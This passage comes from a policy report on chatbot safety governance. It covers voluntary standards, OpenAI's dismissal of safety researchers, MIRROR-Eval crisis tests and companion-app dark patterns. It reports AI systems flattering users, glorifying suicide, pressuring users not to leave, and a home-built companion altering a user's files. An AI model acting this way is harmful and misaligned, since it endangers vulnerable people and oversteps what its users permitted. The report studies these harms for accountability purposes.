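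The Future of Life Institute (2026) gave no company in its index a grade above C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, and Mistral came last. Mistral had signed the EU's entire Code of Practice, while Meta, which refused to sign any of it, did not fail. The Code and the index cover different things, and a young company may have promised more than it has yet done. But customers should not rely on a signature in place of evidence of how a company behaves.

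The index has the same limit as the study by Wang and colleagues. The experts could not inspect companies' internal records, so a company that publishes more gives them more to reward, and perhaps more to criticise. The average of their seven opinions also does not show how much they disagreed. The grades are a reasonable guide to which companies explain themselves well, but a much rougher guide to which chatbot is safest for a teenager.

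### OpenAI's dismissed researchers and the evaluator METR

An auditor hired under the Accord should be able to see more than these outsiders, but will still need help from the company's staff. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the signing, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

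The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

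Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. A company needs rules on what employees may share with outsiders, even invited evaluators, because the material may include trade secrets or users' conversations. The researchers may also have broken such a rule while doing what they believed their work required.

Whoever is right, the dispute may make evaluators' work harder. Employees know which tests a company ran, which results worried people and which logs are worth requesting, but an evaluator arriving at the company does not. An evaluator who saw only OpenAI's test results for the GPT-4o update would not have learned that staff were worried about sycophancy. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for speaking too frankly, they will answer evaluators' questions but volunteer nothing, as the drug company's officers did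 with government inspectors.

An audit contract could deal with part of this problem by stating which employees the auditor may interview without a manager present, and what kinds of information those employees may share without permission. Employees would then know the limits, and the company would have a clear rule to enforce. The reported terms of the Accord include no such protection.

### Whether voluntary standards work without penalties

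Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary standards. ISO and the IEC published their AI standard two years before California's first chatbot law took effect. The Accord's signatories are to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the first audits under California's Adam's Law are due by January 2029.

Standards bodies can also draw on people whom a legislature would struggle to employ. Clinicians, suicide prevention specialists and AI developers designed VERA-MH together, and they can revise it whenever chatbots change. A company can use the same standard in every country, while the New Mexico court's order on Meta's chatbots protects only people in New Mexico. AILuminate already exists in several languages.

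MLCommons cites car safety as a precedent. After independent crash tests began to award stars, the share of cars with five stars in one large market rose from almost zero to more than 86%. The comparison is encouraging, but carmakers improved under a system that made low ratings hard to hide. The American crash tests differ from AILuminate in that a government agency runs them, manufacturers cannot ask it to leave out a bad result, and the law requires dealers to show the ratings on new cars.

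The chemical industry provides a closer comparison. Its American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with their neighbours, but the association did not punish those that ignored them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members with those of other chemical firms. Members improved no faster than the others, and the estimates suggest they improved somewhat more slowly. Firms that polluted more than usual for their line of business were also more likely to join.

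King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A firm with a poor record gains the most from a respectable label, and if nobody checks its conduct, it can get the label without paying to change. Firms that comply then bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

The Accord may do better than Responsible Care, which at first had no outside auditors. The Accord has only six signatories, all famous, so journalists will notice if one has no auditor in January. A company that publicly promises an audit and never gets one might also face a claim for deceiving consumers, the kind that eight states have brought against OpenAI. But once all six have hired auditors, the public will have no obvious way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

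King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises only because a federal law required factories to report toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Researchers have no comparable public record of what chatbots say to people in distress, so they cannot repeat the study for the companies that signed the Accord.

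## What the cases have in common and what measurements show

In most of the cases, outsiders found the harm, and nobody with legal power has tested whether the company's repair works.

| Case | Who found the harm? | Who could compel an answer? | What changed, and how fast? | Who outside the company checked the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Users, after staff had doubts | Nobody at the time | Rollback began within three days | Nobody, for the new release rules |
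| Meta's chatbot rules | A leaker and Reuters | The FTC and state courts | Meta deleted passages when Reuters asked, and limited teenagers' chats within weeks | Nobody |
| Air Canada | A customer | A tribunal | Payment after 15 months | Nobody |
| New York City | Reporters | Nobody, except voters | New warnings within days, shutdown after 22 months | The same reporters |
| Character.AI | A teenager's mother | A federal court | Ban on open-ended chat for minors, 21 months after the death | No published test |
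| Suits against OpenAI | Families, then governments | State and federal courts | Parental controls a month after the Raines sued | The Youth AI Safety Institute |
| California's two laws | Families and the press | Prosecutors and injured users | First duties in January 2026, stricter ones from July 2027 | Auditors, by January 2029 |
| Replika in Italy | The press | The Garante | Luka blocked Italy at once and added age checks within months | The Garante, in 2025 |
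| ChatGPT in Italy | The Garante, after a data breach | The Garante, until a court annulled its decision | New privacy tools within about a month | The Garante |
| Grok's images | Users of X, researchers and reporters | Regulators in several countries | Limits for all users within about three weeks | Reporters; regulators are still investigating |
| EU AI Act | No chatbot case yet | The AI Office | Notices that users are dealing with AI, from August 2026 | No published check |
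| China's companion rules | Reporters and officials | The CAC | Large platforms closed custom characters by the deadline | Officials and a newspaper |
| Standards and pledges | Outside testers | Nobody | Accord signatories to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Certifiers and auditors whom the companies choose |

### Patterns and exceptions

Companies were best placed to observe their own chatbots, yet users, reporters, parents or a customer usually reported the problems. The table exaggerates this pattern because faults that companies catch before release seldom become public. Anthropic says it found and dealt with one such fault, a spam risk, before launch. Public cases therefore cannot show how often internal checks succeed.

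In two of the disputes over deaths, OpenAI may have detected the danger on its own. It had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, and the Raines allege that its software flagged their son's messages. If the plaintiffs are right, better detection would have changed little, because nobody at the company was required to act on what it detected.

Companies made the quickest repairs without being ordered to, but they also decided how far those repairs went. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that was still sycophantic, and Meta kept other passages that Reuters had flagged. The exception is Italy, where the Garante's urgent orders made two chatbots unavailable almost at once. Fines, damages and new laws took a year or more.

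Those who could compel a company to act rarely retested its chatbot. Reporters and non-profits did most of the retesting, but they lacked that power. The Garante both retested Replika and compelled its company to act, though it was slow to do so.

Retesting found gaps in New York's chatbot, Replika's age checks, ChatGPT's parental alerts, Grok's paywall and a Chinese companion app. Testers tend to pick products they already distrust, and successful repairs are less newsworthy, so repairs are probably better than these cases suggest. For example, psychiatrists who tried GPT-5 found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

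### How six products treated the same users in crisis

These retests used different questions on different dates, so their results cannot be used to rank the products. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six products with the same invented users in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and one member works for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

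Their test, MIRROR-Eval, uses six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each persona appears at two stages, first having suicidal thoughts and then explicitly planning suicide. A language model played the persona for 20 turns against the public version of each product. The team tried three of Character.AI's characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist), which brought the number of configurations to eight. They ran ten conversations for each combination of configuration, persona and stage, 960 in total.

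Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked each of the chatbot's turns in the transcripts for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human company, and seven protective ones, such as referring the user to help. Liao and colleagues classed a conversation as "high-intensity" harm if the model applied at least five labels for harmful behaviour to it.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful labels |
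|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude received at least one harmful label in nearly half of their conversations.

The gap in crisis referrals was even wider. When the personas expressed suicidal thoughts, the companion apps referred them to help or named a crisis resource in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the four general models. At the planning stage, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika replied as though she were going to bed. Character.AI's content filter interrupted one conversation about planning, but only at the 18th turn, and the chat then resumed.

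A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and reached the threshold for high-intensity harm about as often. Its harm rate rose from 65% when personas had suicidal thoughts to 100% when they were planning suicide, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%.

Grok and Character.AI both did badly, but the percentages make them look more alike than they were, because the threshold of five labels counts every kind of harm equally. At the planning stage, about two-thirds of Grok's labels were for taking the place of professional care or human company. Character.AI's best friend more often did something worse, averaging about six labels per conversation for glorifying suicide, moving the user closer to acting or giving harmful instructions, compared with just over one for Grok.

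The judge is the weakest part of the test. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not the judge's decisions about conversations. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most in companion apps between the two stages, and the researchers then revised the definitions. They also acknowledge that a single judge may favour some developers' models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same company, although Claude scored better than GPT-5.5.

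Some of the labels are debatable too. Grok told the 13-year-old persona that her wish to vanish was a real feeling that mattered. The judge marked this as validating harmful beliefs, but some readers would call it sympathy. These doubts matter most when the differences between products are small, and they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Claude and Character.AI.

### Why the scores do not show the effect of a law

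A bad score in MIRROR-Eval does not prove that a company broke the law. A referral rate of 5.4% looks hard to reconcile with California's SB 243, which has required a crisis protocol since January 2026. But that law protects people in California, and the researchers set their personas in Singapore, with local family backgrounds and some Singlish (Singaporean English). A company may run its full crisis procedure only where a law requires it, and its detector may miss distress in Singlish that it would catch in American English. The labels are also based on clinical guidance, not the wording of any statute.

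The scores also don't show why the products differ. Companion apps sell a relationship, most of their makers have far less money than Google or OpenAI, and each company faces different lawsuits and regulators. Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the failures come from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. Being small or selling companionship cannot explain every poor score, because Grok also did badly, and its maker xAI, now part of SpaceX, is well funded and offers a general assistant.

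The three Character.AI characters are the closest to a controlled comparison, because they share a company, a model and legal exposure. Their harm rates differ by less than eight percentage points. The choice of character affected the kind of harm more than the rate. With personas who had suicidal thoughts, the bully averaged 4.6 labels per conversation for shaming the user, and the best friend averaged almost none. The therapist had the highest harm rate of the three, so its name does not indicate that it is safer.

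The 960 conversations also involve only six invented people. Running a persona ten times shows how consistently a product treats that persona, but not how it would treat a different one. The team has released its code and data for research, so someone could repeat the test with American personas and accounts in California.

### Manipulative design in five companion apps

A company can also put pressure on users through buttons, prices and notifications, which MIRROR-Eval does not cover. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined these in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 apps, the team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, chose the five most popular that focus on customisable relationships. In November 2025 one researcher followed a set script in each app, from signing up to buying and cancelling a subscription.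 Two researchers then independently annotated most of each session's recording and compared their notes.

They counted 276 "dark patterns", designs that steer users' choices or information in ways that benefit the company and disadvantage the user, whether or not anyone intended this. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing, late or false information, 100 involved skewed or restricted choices, and 89 fitted neither group.

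Many of the tactics were familiar sales tricks, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X for declining. Others exploited the user's relationship with the character. Paradot told the user that a character had formed memories of them, then asked for payment to view those memories. Linky, Paradot and Replika measure the relationship in levels, and reaching a new level can unlock more "intimacy". When the researchers told Nomi's character that they were going to delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" Linky also let users spend in-app currency on random draws of cards, which resembles the unpredictable rewards covered by a provision that legislators dropped from SB 243.

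Replika had 50 dark patterns in the two main groups, and the other apps had between 31 and 37. The Garante had fined Replika's maker seven months earlier but had not examined how Replika sold subscriptions. A company can therefore satisfy a regulator on one subject and keep pressuring its users in ways the regulator did not examine.

The totals are a rough guide because a small nuisance counts as much as a serious manipulation, and an app with more screens has more to count. The annotators disagreed about 12% of the patterns that fitted neither main group, often because they could not decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The script also covered only a new user's first days. The team made its recordings before SB 243 took effect, so anyone who repeats the script now can see what has changed.

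### Promises that nobody inspects

Hardly any company in these cases relied on internal measures alone for long, because lawsuits, official letters or new laws soon followed. OpenAI before its April 2025 update and Meta before the leak came closest to doing so. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it, and Meta's reviewers had approved romantic conversations with children.

The scores of Claude and GPT-5.5 show that developers can make a chatbot much safer than most companion apps. But developers may not do so unprompted, since OpenAI introduced many of its protections after the Raines sued. Harm rates in MIRROR-Eval range from 10% to 92.5%, so if safety is left to each company, a user in crisis depends on having picked the right app.

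Older industries provide some evidence on when companies keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to follow through.

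The White House Accord carries no legal penalty, but no regulator monitors the companies under it either. Character.AI's ban on minors and Meta's suspension of AI characters for teenagers both came while the companies faced lawsuits, so they resemble the promises made under threat, which plants kept less often. This does not mean that threats backfire, because a threat may produce a promise from a company that would otherwise have made none, and such a company is likely to be less committed from the start.

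Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement, which agrees with King and Lenox's findings on the chemical industry. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions far more easily than a chatbot's behavior in private conversations.

### Standards without a penalty

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares self-regulation with other arrangements for governing AI in use. It lists 20 tools, such as checking customers' identities, filtering a model's answers and shutting off access, and rates each one in four scenarios. It calls a tool a "lever" in a scenario where it is central to what the people in charge can do. Cloud platforms that police the models they host have ten levers, national regulators seven, and countries acting together five. Industry self-regulation has only one, letting outsiders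 follow a model's written reasoning.

These ratings are one person's judgement. A second person rechecked seven of the tools, but only for whether the technology was ready, and nobody rechecked the ratings for the four scenarios. Self-regulation also scores lower because Ansari defines it to exclude independent certifiers, then rates three tools as impossible under it because they need a trusted outside verifier. An industry scheme with accredited auditors could score higher. The paper also covers AI services in general, not chatbots specifically.

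The taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that voluntary standards fail, but it does identify a real limit, which is that a voluntary body can bind only its members. Testing does not have to depend on a company's cooperation. The IMDA team used the public version of each product and named every one, whereas developers can ask MLCommons to leave their models out of its published results. Still, a company that does badly in MIRROR-Eval faces no penalty beyond the publicity.

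### What a notice can and cannot fix

Disclosure duties work best when users are harmed because they lack information. Clear prices and simple instructions for cancelling would remove many of the faults that Rauh and colleagues counted.

A notice that the user is talking to AI probably does much less against emotional dependence. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine described their companions as romantic partners. One woman had set a timer that started the model at regular intervals, and the model once looked up a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She knew she had programmed the timer, but she described the search as "something he decided at that moment". Ten enthusiasts from one social media platform do not represent ordinary users, but these women already knew everything a notice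 could have told them and still felt that their companions had minds of their own.

Duties to publish information have a different weakness. Outsiders may not be able to interpret what is published or what is missing, as with the hiring audits under New York City's Local Law 144. The counts of crisis referrals that California will collect could mislead too. In the answer about wishing to vanish, Grok also gave the persona, a 13-year-old girl in Singapore, two American crisis lines. That answer would add to a company's total even though the lines are of little use to her.

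### Outside checks with sanctions behind them

Italy and China have come closest to combining duties inside the company with an outside check and real sanctions. Companies in both countries changed their products, but the Garante and Chinese reporters still found serious faults afterwards. The combination can push companies to change their products and reveal inadequate fixes, but it does not guarantee a safe chatbot.

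Nobody has published comparable measurements from before and after either intervention, so the size of the improvement is unknown. California's version is too new to judge. The evidence for the combination is therefore mostly indirect, coming from Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants and from the failures of weaker arrangements.

### Companions that no operator controls

All these arrangements rely on a company that offers the chatbot to the public. Someone who builds a companion at home is both its operator and its user. Six of the ten women Feng and colleagues interviewed had never programmed before they started building one.

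The researchers also read the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four ordinary assistants. Both kinds can keep memories, run while the user is away and send messages unprompted, but they use these abilities differently. An assistant called Sentient uses idle time to tidy its records about the user. A companion called pulse can save a note about its own afternoon and may later mention it as if it had spent the day somewhere. Another companion, Miru, can send a greeting after a long silence.

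Whether a limit holds depends on how the builder wrote it. A few lines of code can block all messages during quiet hours, but an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The software in a project called dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model produces a marker for silence. Users cannot tell from the conversation whether a limit is in the code or the prompt. After her companion altered files on her computer, one woman restricted it to reading them.

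Feng and colleagues did not run the software, so they can describe what the code allows but not how often anything goes wrong. They suggest that people who publish such projects build in firmer limits, such as asking for confirmation before each action and sending nothing by default. This would help beginners, who tend to keep the default settings, but any user could remove the limits.

If a home-built companion runs on a commercial model, the law can still cover the developer, and the developer's training and usage rules continue to apply. If the user instead downloads a model and runs it at home, the developer cannot monitor the conversations.

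### A study that could separate the effects

Researchers could use California's timetable to measure the effects of different rules. Before most duties under Adam's Law start in July 2027, they could open accounts for invented teenagers and adults in California and in states without a companion chatbot law, then run the same conversations every month. Raters who did not know the state or the date would score the answers, and clinicians would check a sample.

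The researchers would then compare the change in California with the change elsewhere:

effect of the law = (California after − California before) − (other states after − other states before)

Suppose crisis referrals to teenagers rose from 40% to 75% of conversations in California and from 40% to 60% in the other states. The estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, and the other 20 points of California's rise would reflect whatever changed everywhere, such as a better model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the researchers would need about 320 conversations per product in each of the four groups. MIRROR-Eval had 60 per product at each stage.

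If a company changes its chatbot nationwide because of California's law, this comparison would give an estimate close to zero even though the law had worked. Comparing answers to teenagers with answers to adults partly solves this problem, because Adam's Law mainly protects minors. If answers to teenagers improved across the country in July 2027 and answers to adults did not, the law would be a likely cause, although a new lawsuit over children could have the same effect.

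A separate comparison, between large and small companies, could show whether audits help. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million have the same main duties from July 2027 but no audit until 2032. If large and small companies improved together in 2027 and only the large ones improved again around their first audits, the audits probably helped. This result would be less certain because large and small companies differ in many other ways and only a few large ones offer companion chatbots.

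The testing should begin before 1 January 2027, when some of SB 243's duties towards minors appear to lapse for six months. One of these duties, reminding minors every three hours to take a break, is easy to test. If companies switch the reminders off in January and bring back similar limits in July, they were probably acting only because the law required it.

Tests with simulated users can show whether a chatbot changed, but not whether fewer people were harmed. Researchers would need anonymised data on real conversations to find that out, and Adam's Law does not give them that data.
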